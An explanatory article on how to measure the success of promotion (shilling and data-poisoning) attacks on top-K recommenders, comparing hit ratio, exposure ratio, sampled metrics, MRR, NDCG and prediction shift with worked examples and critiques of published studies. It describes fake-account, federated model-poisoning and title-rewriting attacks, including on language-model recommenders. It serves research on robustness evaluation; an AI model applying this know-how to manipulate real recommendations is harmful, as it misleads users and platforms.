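# Measuring the success of promotion attacks on top-K recommendation

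## What a promotion attack tries to change

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue, such as products in an online shop, films on a streaming service or posts in a feed. A promotion attack feeds the system false data so that one chosen item, the target item, appears in more users' recommendations. Sellers who want more sales have an obvious motive, but *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also mentions people who want to spread an ideology or misinformation. Older papers use the terms "shilling" or "push" attacks for much the same thing.

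Whether an attack worked depends on what the recommender does with its data and on which people the attacker hoped to reach.

### From past behaviour to a list

A recommender works from a record of what users have done. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides this record into explicit feedback, such as star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as purchases, browsing history or mouse movements. Implicit feedback is far more common in real systems, according to *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020). That paper stores it in a table with one row per user and one column per item, with a 1 where the user bought or watched the item and a 0 where nothing is known, which does not imply dislike. Most users have interacted with only a small part of the catalogue, so most entries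 are 0, and the recommender has to estimate which of these are likely to become 1. Each estimate is a score for one user and one item.

For each user, the system then sorts the items by score and keeps the K highest, usually after leaving out items the user already has. These K items are the user's top-K list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) use this rule in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, with N in place of K. K tends to be small because screens are small. For example, Prime Video's web page shows six recommendations beside each title, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*.

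Real services add steps before and after the sorting. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common design with three stages. Candidate generation narrows a huge catalogue to a manageable pool, scoring ranks that pool, and re-ranking adjusts the order for things like diversity and freshness. Re-ranking can remove an item that scored well, so anyone who reports that an attack got an item "into the list" should say which stage produced that list.

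Some newer recommenders generate a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence, instead of scoring a fixed pool of items. They then keep the K items whose codes are most probable. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies these systems, which large short-video platforms already run. The change has a limited effect on measurement, since the output is still a top-K list that either contains the target item or does not.

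### Collaborative filtering, and why false accounts work

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which means they base at least part of their scores on other people's behaviour. If two customers have bought many of the same things, the purchases of one are a fair guide to what the other might want next. The table below shows purchases of five items by five real users and two fake ones.

| Account | Tent | Boots | Headlamp | Novel | Stove |
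|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This example starts with the five real users and a deliberately crude scoring rule. To score an item for Ana, the recommender counts the purchases that each of the item's other owners shares with her, then adds up those counts. The headlamp gets 3 because Ben shares two purchases with Ana and Cara shares one. The novel gets 1 because Eli shares one. The stove gets 0 because its only owner, Dev, shares none. If K is 1, Ana sees the headlamp.

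The first fake account shares two purchases with Ana, so it raises the stove's score for Ana from 0 to 2. The headlamp still scores higher, at 3, so Ana's list doesn't change. The second fake account raises the stove's score to 4, and the stove replaces the headlamp. Ben sees the stove after the first fake account, because Ben's highest-scoring item before the attack was the novel, with a score of 1. Cara and Eli share only one purchase with each fake account and still see the tent and the boots. Dev already owns the stove, so no attack can make the system recommend it to Dev.

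So two fake accounts changed two of the five lists. They also raised the stove's score for Cara and Eli, but not enough to change their lists. A score can rise a lot without changing the list, and the rise needed differs from user to user.

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues give a similar example with star ratings in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. Alice's nearest neighbour among a bookshop's customers disliked a book, so the system predicts that she will rate it 2. The book's author, Eve, then adds three false profiles. One of them resembles Alice more than any real customer does, and the prediction rises to 5. The paper attributes this weakness to the openness of such systems, since anyone can add a profile and nothing in a row of the table marks it as false.

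Recommenders can also compare items instead of customers. Amazon's long-running method treats item B as related to item A if people who buy A are more likely than the average customer to buy B. An attacker has less influence over this method because real customers' purchases make up most of the evidence about any pair of items. In experiments by Mobasher and colleagues, the item-based method held up better against simple attacks, but it was still vulnerable to false profiles that pair the target item with items a particular group of customers likes.

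A third family of methods, matrix factorisation, uses learned numbers instead of visible neighbours. Each user and each item gets a vector, which is a short list of numbers. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and an item with (0.8, 0.3) give a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Training adjusts all the vectors until the scores are close to the known entries of the table. The stove has a single vector for all users, so when fake accounts move it towards the vectors of people who buy tents and boots, its score changes for every real user, most of all for those whose vectors resemble the fake ones.

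Many such models also learn how highly an item is rated in general. Koren and colleagues give the example of predicting how a user called Joe would rate *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, so the estimate is 3.9 stars before accounting for his particular tastes. Many fake five-star ratings would increase the 0.5 and so raise the film's predicted rating for every user. An attacker can therefore try to raise an item's score for everyone or match it more closely to certain users' tastes, and the item will appear in different users' lists depending on the approach.

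### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

The attacks described so far are all data poisoning, in which the attacker opens fake accounts, uses them to generate false activity and waits for the system to train on it. The number of fake accounts is the attack budget, which papers usually give as a percentage of real users. Mao and colleagues give the example of a platform with a million users, where 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. They say that attacks in earlier research typically needed more than 1%, so many people doubted that such attacks were practical at scale.

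Federated recommenders give attackers a different route. Each user's history and vector stay on that user's device, and a central server holds only the shared parts, chiefly the item vectors. *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system is trained. In each round, the server picks some of the users, and their devices download the current shared model. Each device uses its own data to compute a correction to the model, called a gradient, and sends it back. The server averages and applies these corrections without ever seeing the users' purchases, then starts the next round.

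An attacker who controls a few of these devices can make them send back any correction, including one computed to raise the target item's ranking. This is called model poisoning. It acts on the shared model directly, so the attacker doesn't need to invent purchases.

Papers disagree about whether data poisoning still works against federated recommenders. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) says existing attacks stop working because they rely on seeing other users' interactions, which nobody can see under federation. *PipAttack* says an attacker can still use false purchases but needs more of them, or more accounts, which makes the attack easier to spot. The second view seems better, because a device that trains honestly on made-up purchases still sends an update that favours the target item, though a weaker one than a purpose-built update. Attacks in the literature have since moved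 to tampering with the updates themselves, which *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) calls the mainstream approach in the federated case.

The share of malicious users reported for model poisoning attacks has shrunk. Rong and colleagues report that *PipAttack* needed about 10% of users to be malicious, while their own attack worked with 3%. In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report strong results with 0.1%. These experiments differ in their data and in the attacker's goal, so the figures are better evidence of a decline than of its rate.

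Both routes can be measured by their effect on the top-K lists of real users. In a federated recommender, however, a user's score for an item depends on a vector that never leaves the user's device, so the operator of a live system cannot work out from the server's data alone who would see the target item. A researcher who simulates all the devices on a public dataset has every user's vector and can compute the lists.

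### The attack as a problem within a problem

An attacker who wants the best result for a given budget faces two nested tasks. The outer one is to choose the fake data. The inner one is the recommender's ordinary training, which takes in real and fake data together and over which the attacker has no other control. Every candidate set of fake data has to go through the inner task before anyone can tell how good it is. In symbols:

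$$\max_{F \in B} \; J\big(\theta^*(F);\, S\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(F) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(R \cup F;\, \theta)$$

R is the real data and F the fake data. B is the set of all fake datasets that the budget allows, for instance those with at most m accounts that each rate at most n items besides the target. θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its training error, and θ*(F) for the parameters that training produces when F is added to R. S is a set of real users, and the objective J measures how well the target item does among them. Tang and colleagues set out the problem in this form, as does Wang, Yu and colleagues' survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024).

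Fake users appear in the second half of the formula and not in S. They affect the model, but the attacker gains nothing when the model recommends a stove to an account that nobody shops with. Counting fake users would overstate the attack's success, since their recommendations are often the easiest to change.

The problem can't be solved exactly in practice. The attacker can set each cell of the fake rows in the 0/1 table to either value, so ten fake accounts and a catalogue of 100 items already allow 2^1000 different datasets. Fang and colleagues, who work with whole-number ratings, class their version as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Published attacks are approximations, so a robustness test measures only what one attack achieved. When that attack fails, a better choice of F may still exist.

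An attacker can seldom retrain the real system repeatedly, as the formula requires. Attackers usually optimise the fake data against a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and hope that the data also work on the recommender under attack, called the victim model. Tang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments on learned attacks for using the same model in both roles, which assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge. An attack that succeeds on the surrogate may not succeed on the victim, so attack success should be measured on the victim model's lists.

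Papers differ on the remaining two, S and J. Many attacks count all real users and maximize some version of the hit ratio, the share of those users whose list contains the target item. Others aim at a narrower group. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of an author of a children's fantasy book, who would much rather reach fans of Harry Potter than readers of gardening books. For Yan and colleagues, the attacker wants the item in the lists of a target group, such as older people who might buy health supplements, and as far as possible out of everyone else's, partly because a narrow attack is harder to notice. The same lists can therefore count as a success under one of these objectives and a failure under another.

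### A camping stove and two attacks

Suppose an online shop shows each of its 1,000 real users a list of 10 items. The target item is a camping stove. The shop does not recommend things people already own, and 40 users own the stove, so 960 real users are eligible, meaning the system could still recommend the stove to them. The seller cares most about the shop's 60 hikers, the target group, of whom 10 own the stove and 50 are eligible. Of the 940 users outside the target group, 910 are eligible.

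Without an attack, the stove is in the lists of 12 people, 2 hikers and 10 others. Attack A tries to raise the stove's ranking for everyone, while Attack B targets the hikers. After each attack, the shop retrains its recommender on the real and fake data, with the following results for the real users' lists.

| Users | All | Already own the stove | Eligible | Stove in list, no attack | Stove in list, attack A | Stove in list, attack B |
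|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers | 60 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Others | 940 | 30 | 910 | 10 | 182 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 12 | 192 | 48 |

Attack A put the stove in 192 lists, and attack B put it in 48. But attack B reached 30 hikers and few other users, while attack A reached only 10 hikers. Which attack was more successful?

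## Counting the users who are shown the item

If every user counts equally, attack A was more successful because it put the stove in 192 lists, while attack B put it in 48. Papers usually report this count as a share of users, since 192 lists would mean little in a shop with ten million customers. The share depends on which users the evaluator counts, how many items the attacker promotes, how long the lists are and which other items compete for a place. Papers differ in these choices but often use the same name for the resulting measures.

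The hit ratio, HR@K, is the number of hits divided by the number of real users:

$$\mathrm{HR@}K(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in L_K(u)\,\big]$$

U is the set of real users, t is the target item and L_K(u) is user u's top-K list. The term in the sum is 1 if the list contains the target and 0 otherwise.

The exposure ratio, ER@K, divides by eligible users only and averages over the target items when there are several:

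$$\mathrm{ER@}K(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{\big|\{u \in U_t : t \in L_K(u)\}\big|}{|U_t|}$$

T is the set of target items, and U_t is the set of real users who have not already interacted with item t.

With the shop's lists of 10 items, attack A has an HR@10 of 192/1,000 = 19.2% and an ER@10 of 192/960 = 20.0%. Attack B has an HR@10 of 4.8% and an ER@10 of 5.0%.

### The hit ratio as the attacker's goal

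Older studies often reported how far an attack moved the target's predicted rating, which can change without changing anyone's list. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, instead designed their attack to maximise the hit ratio. Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, credit that paper for the objective and apply it to recommenders that use neural networks. *The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023) defines the hit ratio as the probability that the target appears in an actual user's list, which equals the fraction of users who are shown the target if every user is equally likely to be drawn.

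Results from Huang and colleagues illustrate the usual size of these numbers. They used ratings by 943 people on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. The hit ratio of randomly chosen target films rose from 0.25% to 1.51%, and that of unpopular films rose from 0 to 2.06%. This means that about 47 fake accounts got an unpopular film shown to about 19 real people. Each hit ratio is an average over ten target films and 30 trainings of the recommender. The training was repeated because a neural network trained twice on the same data can produce different lists.

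### All users or eligible users

For a single target item, HR@K = (1 − p) × ER@K, where p is the share of real users who already have the item. Only 4% of the shop's users own the stove, so the choice between the two ratios hardly matters there.

The hit ratio and the exposure ratio differ widely for popular items. Suppose the target is a tent that 400 of the 1,000 users own, and an attack puts it in the lists of 300 of the other 600. The hit ratio is 30% (300 of 1,000) and the exposure ratio is 50% (300 of 600). Even if the attack put the tent in all 600 lists, the hit ratio would be only 60%. If 80% of users owned the tent, the exposure ratio would be five times the hit ratio.

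Many papers promote unpopular items, which keeps the gap between the two ratios small. In their MovieLens experiment, Huang and colleagues call a film unpopular if it has fewer than six ratings, so at most 5 of the 943 users are ineligible. For a popular target, it is best to report both ratios or the counts behind them.

Readers can't tell a measure's denominator from its name. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the name "HitRatio" but divides by the users who have not rated the target. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes its hit ratio as a percentage of normal users, but its formula includes only those who have not interacted with the item. *VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of recommenders built from language-model agents, has the opposite mismatch,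 with an "exposure rate" that divides by all real users.

| Paper | Name of the measure | Users in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues (2018) | Hit ratio | All real users |
| Huang and colleagues | Hit ratio | All real users |
| Mao and colleagues | Hit ratio (HR@20) | All real users evaluated |
| Chen and colleagues | HitRatio | Eligible users |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* | Hit ratio | Eligible users |
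| Yan and colleagues | Exposure ratio (ER@K) | Eligible users |
| Hao and colleagues | Exposure rate (E@K) | All real users |

The exposure ratio can exceed 100% when a recommender can suggest items people already have, such as a coffee they have bought before from a grocery shop. This can happen if the evaluator counts hits among all users but divides by the number of eligible users. The formula in Yan and colleagues has this form, but the ratio stays within 100% there because their recommender ranks only items that are new to the user. If a recommender can repeat items, the evaluator should count only eligible users in both the hits and the denominator.

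### More than one target item

A seller may want to promote a whole product line. With five target items, an evaluator can compute the share of users who are shown each item and average the five shares, or compute the share of users who are shown at least one of the five. Suppose each item is in 2% of the lists, independently of the others. The first method gives 2%. A list contains none of the five items with probability 0.98^5 ≈ 0.904, so the second method gives about 9.6%.

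Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong, since the same fake accounts may promote all five items to the same people. If each item is shown to 20 of 1,000 users, the any-item figure is 2% when the same 20 people see all five items and 10% when no one sees more than one. The average is 2% in both cases, so it measures how many places the attacker won, not how many people saw at least one target.

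The average also cannot reach 100% when there are more targets than places in each list. With 20 target items and lists of 10, an attack that filled every list with targets would average only 50%.

Some definitions don't specify how to count users when there are several target items. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) reports a "display rate", the fraction of target users whose top-K results "include the target items", for 20 target items and 20 target users. This could mean the fraction of users shown at least one of the items, the fraction shown all of them, or the average fraction per item. If each item independently reached 2% of users, the average would be 2%, but about 33% of users would be shown at least one item.

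With several items, the result also depends on how their ratios are combined. Suppose one item has 90 hits among 900 eligible users and another has 50 among 100. The exposure ratio (ER@K) is the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%, which gives an item with few eligible users as much weight as any other. Dividing total hits by total eligible users instead gives 140/1,000, or 14%.

### The length of the list and the size of the catalogue

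Every item in a user's top 10 is also in that user's top 20, so HR@20 can't be lower than HR@10 for the same rankings. A larger catalogue makes hits less likely. If the target had a random position in a ranking of n items, it would be in the top K with probability K/n. With lists of 10 and a catalogue of 10,000, that is 0.1%, or about one of the stove's 960 eligible users. The chance is slightly higher for users who already have many items, because the recommender leaves those items out of the ranking.

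K/n is also the average hit ratio over the whole catalogue for any recommender that fills its lists. Each user's list has K places, so the hit ratios of all n items add up to K. Popular items usually take more than an equal share of the places, so an unpopular target's hit ratio tends to be below K/n before the attack.

This reference point differs widely between datasets. The MovieLens-1M dataset has 3,706 films, so a randomly placed film has an HR@20 of 0.54%. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) uses an Amazon dataset with 54,542 beauty products, so a randomly placed product has an HR@10 of 0.018%. A hit ratio of 0.5% would be slightly below the random rate for the films and about 27 times the random rate for the beauty products.

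### Ranking the target against a sample

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes time, so some evaluators rank the item of interest against a small random sample of other items. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) cites papers that used samples of about 100 items for catalogues of up to two million. Those papers measured accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker's target item.

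Let r be the target's true rank among n items, and let m be the number of sampled competitors. Each competitor ranks above the target with probability p = (r − 1)/(n − 1). The target is in the sampled top K if at most K − 1 competitors rank above it, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}$$

Suppose the camping shop sells 10,000 items, and a new attack moves the stove from rank 5,000 to rank 500 for every eligible user. Nobody's top-10 list contains the stove before or after the attack, so the true exposure ratio stays at 0. An evaluator then ranks the stove against only 99 random items. Before the attack, about 50 of them rank above the stove, so it almost never makes the sampled top 10. After the attack, about five do, and it makes the sampled top 10 in 97% of cases.

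| True rank of the stove among 10,000 items | In the real top 10? | Chance of a place in the sampled top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 100% |
| 100 | No | 100% |
| 500 | No | 97% |
| 1,000 | No | 47% |
| 2,000 | No | 0.3% |

The top 10 places are a tenth of the 100 items, so the sampled figure shows roughly whether the stove is in the top tenth of the catalogue, which here is the top 1,000.

Sampling can also reverse the order of two recommenders. Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, give an example with 10,000 items and five test cases. One recommender ranks the right item 100th every time. Another ranks it 2nd once and 212th or lower in the other four cases. On the full catalogue, their top-10 hit ratios are 0% and 20%. Against 99 sampled items, the ratios become 100% and about 57%, so the recommender with no real hits scores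 higher. Averaging over more samples doesn't remove this error, because it is a bias.

Krichene and Rendle offer a correction that scales the sampled rank up to the full catalogue. If the target comes s-th among the sampled items, its estimated rank is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. In the stove example, second place in the sample becomes an estimated rank of 102, so only first place counts as a top-10 hit. A stove at rank 500 comes first in about 0.6% of samples, close to the true hit rate of 0, but a stove at rank 100 comes first in about 37%. Krichene and Rendle advise avoiding sampling where possible. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) points out that earlier corrections came with no proof that their errors were as small as possible, and derives an estimator meant to have that guarantee.

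Attack studies have also used sampling. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) measures success among 100 sampled items for 500 users who had not interacted with the target. A randomly placed target would have an HR@20 of about 20%, and without an attack the paper reports 19.1% on a book dataset and 19.3% on a music dataset. Its main attack raises these to 93.4% and 45.2%. The targets clearly moved up the rankings, but the 93.4% could have occurred even if almost no one would see the target in a real list. The book dataset has roughly 300,000 items, and a book ranked 30,000th would make the sampled top 20 more than 99% of the time.

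### Recommenders built on language models

Some recommenders describe a user's history in words and have a large language model choose or rank items. Attackers of these systems can rewrite the target's title or description as well as adding fake users. The top-K list may vary from run to run, and the evaluator has to match the model's text to items in the catalogue. It should not count an invented title as a hit, and it should treat the target as the same item after an attacker rewrites its title.

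Zhao and colleagues combine a rewritten title with fake users in a system whose prompt the attacker can't see. They promote five of the least popular items in each dataset and average the results over three runs. On the beauty products dataset, HR@10 rises from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, which they describe as an improvement of about 3.9 times. Among the dataset's 40,226 users, that would be a rise from about 4 people to about 16. The attacker can add fake accounts equal to 2% of users, or about 800.

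How good this result is depends on how the hit ratio combines the five items, which is unclear from the paper's description. If 0.0405% is an average over the items, it is about twice the 0.018% expected from random placement. If it is the share of users who were shown any of the five, it is less than half the roughly 0.092% expected from random placement. On a dataset of 4,058 books, the attack raises HR@50 from 0 to 0.0657%, but random placement would give 1.2% even for a single item.

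Hao and colleagues study systems in which a model keeps a memory in ordinary language for each user and each item, and updates it after every interaction. For each of 100 users, the model ranks about 100 candidate items, always including the target. Random placement would therefore give an exposure rate of about 20% for K = 20. Their attack reaches 54.5% in its best setting and averages 38.4% over six combinations of system and dataset. The strongest competing attack in each combination averages 19.9%, about the same as random placement. For K = 10, where random placement would give about 10%, their attack averages 11.6% and does worse than random in two of the six combinations.

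These percentages apply only when the target is already among the candidates. In a real shop, an earlier stage would first have to select it from the whole catalogue. If that stage selected the target for 2% of users, and the exposure rate among them was 54.5%, about 1.1% of all users would see it.

The denominator is uncertain here too. The published formula divides by all real users, but most of the exposure rates for the dataset of CDs and vinyl records are multiples of 1/99 (54/99 is 54.5%, and 37/99 is 37.4%). One of the 100 users seems to be missing from the count, perhaps because that user already had the target item.

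When lists vary between runs, the evaluator should compute the share of runs in which the target appears in each user's list, then average over users. Counting every user who sees the target in at least one run inflates the result. If every user has a 5% chance of seeing the target in each run, the average stays near 5% however many runs there are, but about 40% of users will see it at least once in ten runs.

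Systems with memories also keep changing after the attack ends. Hao and colleagues measure exposure after a set number of interactions. When they continued for 20 rounds without further interference, the attack's effect gradually faded. An exposure rate for such a system should therefore be reported with the time it was measured.

### Other figures called a hit ratio

Papers also use "HR@K" for accuracy. The evaluator typically hides one of the items each user chose, and the accuracy hit ratio is the share of users whose list includes their hidden item. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would like this ratio to stay the same while the target's hit ratio rises, so a reader who confuses the two can mistake a successful attack for a failed one.

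Hao and colleagues report accuracy as H and attack success as E in the same table. In one setting, H@20 is 0.230 and E@20 is 0.545. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* instead uses H@20 for attack success. Zhao and colleagues use "Hit Ratio" for both, first to score how well a guessed prompt predicts users' real choices and later to report how often the target appears.

A hit can be defined without using a list. In an additional experiment, *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) counts a hit whenever the target's predicted rating is at least 4, and finds none. This doesn't show whether the item would have entered anyone's top-K list, because a prediction of 3.8 could be the highest score for a user who rates everything harshly, and a generous user might have hundreds of items predicted above 4.

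### What a report must state

For someone else to recompute the number, a report needs to give:

- the number of hits and the number of real users counted, how the evaluator chose those users, and whether they include people who already have the target;
- the target items, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the figure is an average or counts users who saw any of them;
- K, the size of the catalogue, and whether the recommender leaves out items the user already has;
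- the stage of the system that produced the lists and the items it ranked, including the size of any sample and whether the target was always in it;
- the number of trainings and runs, how the evaluator combined them, and when the evaluator collected the lists if the system keeps changing.

After attack A and one retraining, the stove was in the final top-10 lists of 192 of the shop's 1,000 real users. Another 40 already owned the stove, so the recommender could not show it to them. For each user, the recommender ranked all 10,000 items in the catalogue except those the user already had.

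## Position in the list and the chance of being seen

Attack A put the stove in 192 people's top-10 lists. The hit ratio would be the same whether the stove came first or tenth in all those lists, although fewer people might notice it in tenth place. Moving the stove from last in the catalogue to eleventh for a user wouldn't change the hit ratio either. Four other measures add some of this detail. One uses the target's predicted rating, and the other three use its rank, which is its place when the recommender sorts the catalogue for a user.

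### Four measures for three users

Suppose the shop predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, each user would give each of its 10,000 items, and sorts the items by that prediction. An attack changes the stove's standing with three eligible users as follows.

| User | Predicted rating before | Predicted rating after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 4.3 | 4.6 | 14 | 1 |
| Gita | 4.1 | 4.2 | 25 | 10 |
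| Hugo | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9,000 | 600 |

Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted rating:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big(p'_{u,t} - p_{u,t}\big)$$

Here p and p′ are the predictions before and after the attack, and U is the set of users counted. The average over the three users is (0.3 + 0.1 + 2.1)/3 = 0.83 stars.

Average rank is the mean of the target's ranks, so a lower value is better for the attacker:

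$$\mathrm{AR}(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} r_u(t)$$

It falls from 3,013 to 204 in the example.

Mean reciprocal rank, MRR@K, gives each user a score of 1 divided by the target's rank, or 0 if the target is outside the top K, and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{MRR@}K(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_u(t) \le K]}{r_u(t)}$$

After the attack, MRR@10 is (1 + 1/10 + 0)/3 = 0.367.

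Normalised discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@K, comes from the evaluation of search engines. It adds up the relevant items in a list, gives less weight to lower places, and divides by the score of the best possible ordering. An evaluator of an attack treats the target as the only relevant item. The best possible score is then 1, for first place, so the division changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}K(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_u(t) \le K]}{\log_2(1 + r_u(t))}$$

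A hit in tenth place scores 1/log₂ 11 = 0.289, so NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.289 + 0)/3 = 0.430. A hit in tenth place counts a tenth as much as one in first place under MRR, but more than a quarter as much under NDCG.

HR@10 is 0.667 after the attack. If the stove had come first for Gita too, HR@10 would not change, but MRR@10 and NDCG@10 would both rise to 0.667.

### Large shifts with few hits

The attack added 2.5 stars to the predicted ratings, 2.1 of them to Hugo's, but the stove is still far from his top 10. Finn's predicted rating rose by only 0.3, and the stove moved to the top of his list.

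Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, warned that prediction shift could mislead in this way. They asked whether a change in the prediction for the 500th item matters if a user looks only at the top ten. They also noted that a rise from 2 stars to 3 means far less than a rise from 4 to 5, because an item with 3 stars seldom reaches a recommendation list. Mobasher and colleagues add that an attack can change other items' scores, so the target may gain stars without overtaking its competitors.

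Lam and Riedl tested this with 7,463 users and 3,404 films from MovieLens. They promoted 22 films and measured the average number that appeared in a user's top 40. Dividing that number by 22 gives the average HR@40 of the target films. If three films tied for the last two places, each counted as two-thirds of a film. Some fake users rated the other films around the overall average, while others rated each film around its own average. The last column below is calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

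| Recommender | Fake users | Prediction shift | Target films per top-40 list, before | Target films per top-40 list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 100, overall average | 0.069 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Item-based | 100, each film's average | 0.471 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| User-based | 100, overall average | 0.830 | 0.57 | 9.97 |
| User-based | 25, each film's average | 1.032 | 0.57 | 7.90 |

For both recommenders, the attack with the larger shift gained fewer places. The difference was greatest for the item-based recommender, where a shift almost seven times as large gained about half as many extra places. These cases are exceptions, as Lam and Riedl found that the measures usually moved in the same direction. They called the overall evidence mixed.

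Another older measure, the share of predictions that an attack fails to push to the maximum rating, did worse. Every promotion attack on the item-based recommender more than doubled the target films' appearances in top-40 lists, yet this share was at least 99.9% each time, which wrongly suggests that the attacks failed. The item-based method rarely predicts 5 stars for any film, and a film doesn't need 5 stars to be recommended.

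New items cause a different problem, because they may have no prediction before the attack. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, Seminario (2015) promoted films with at most one rating and reported prediction shifts above 4. On a scale from 1 to 5, no real prediction can rise by more than 4. The shifts are larger because a new item's starting value is zero, so almost any prediction after the attack would have produced a large shift.

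Prediction shift is still the right measure when a site shows users the predicted rating itself, for instance beside a film they have searched for. For a top-K list, it can at best help explain why an attack succeeded or failed.

### Near misses

Average rank is useful when an attack moves the target a long way up the ranking but not into the top-K list, as in the earlier example of a stove that rose from 5,000th to 500th place. The average rank reflects this rise, but the hit ratio stays at 0, so a reader who saw only the hit ratio might conclude that the recommender resisted the attack. The difference matters for testing robustness, since a larger attack budget might move the stove into the list.

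But users for whom the target ranks very low dominate the average. In the three-user example, 8,400 of the 8,428 places the stove gained were Hugo's. An attack that moved the stove only for Hugo would have brought the average rank down to 213, almost as good as 204, without producing any hits.

An attack can also get an item into some users' top K while its average rank stays close to last. In one experiment on Amazon book data, Mao and colleagues report an HR@20 of about 1.04% and an average rank of about 19,638 in a catalogue of 20,679 items. The book reached the top 20 for about one user in a hundred and was close to last for most of the others. Average rank alone would suggest that the attack failed completely. Mao and colleagues chose the target from the more popular quarter of the catalogue, so an average rank this close to last is odd, and it would be worth confirming that they counted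 ranks from the top.

Mao and colleagues calculate average rank from the target's position among all candidate items, while Seminario uses its position within the top-N list. Seminario's formula divides by the total number of users but doesn't specify a value for users whose list lacks the target. If these users counted as 0, each miss would lower the average and make the attack look more successful.

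Reporting the hit ratio for several list lengths, such as HR@10, HR@100 and HR@1,000, avoids most of these problems. Near misses then count as hits in the longer lists, and a few users for whom the item ranks near the bottom can't dominate the result. The median rank also helps, and in the three-user example it improves from 25 to 10.

### Two checks on a published table

HR, MRR and NDCG all depend on the same ranks, which limits how far apart they can be. A hit adds 1 to the hit count and somewhere between 1/K and 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, while a miss adds 0 to both. Therefore

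$$\frac{\mathrm{HR@}K}{K} \;\le\; \mathrm{MRR@}K \;\le\; \mathrm{HR@}K$$

By the same reasoning, with one relevant item,

$$\frac{\mathrm{HR@}K}{\log_2(K+1)} \;\le\; \mathrm{NDCG@}K \;\le\; \mathrm{HR@}K$$

For K = 10, NDCG must be at least 0.289 times HR, and for K = 20 at least 0.228 times HR. Both bounds still hold when the figures are averaged over several target items or runs, as long as all the figures come from the same users, lists and runs.

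Mao and colleagues report an HR@20 of 1.0448%, so MRR@20 must be at least 0.052% and NDCG@20 at least 0.238%. Their reported values of 0.1684% and 0.3522% are both above these minimums. Dividing MRR by HR gives a rough idea of where the hits were. Here the result is 0.16, or about 1/6, so a typical hit was around sixth place in a list of 20.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, added MRR and NDCG to account for the target's position in the list. Their main table covers attacks aimed at a chosen group, usually of 50 users, with K = 10. One of the two best results, for a popular item in an Amazon games dataset, has an HR of 0.86, an MRR of 0.1433 and an NDCG of 0.1299. The MRR is possible, but the NDCG is too low, at least under the formula above, which would give 0.249 even if all the hits were in tenth place. NDCG with one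 relevant item also can't be lower than MRR, since 1/log₂(1 + r) is never less than 1/r.

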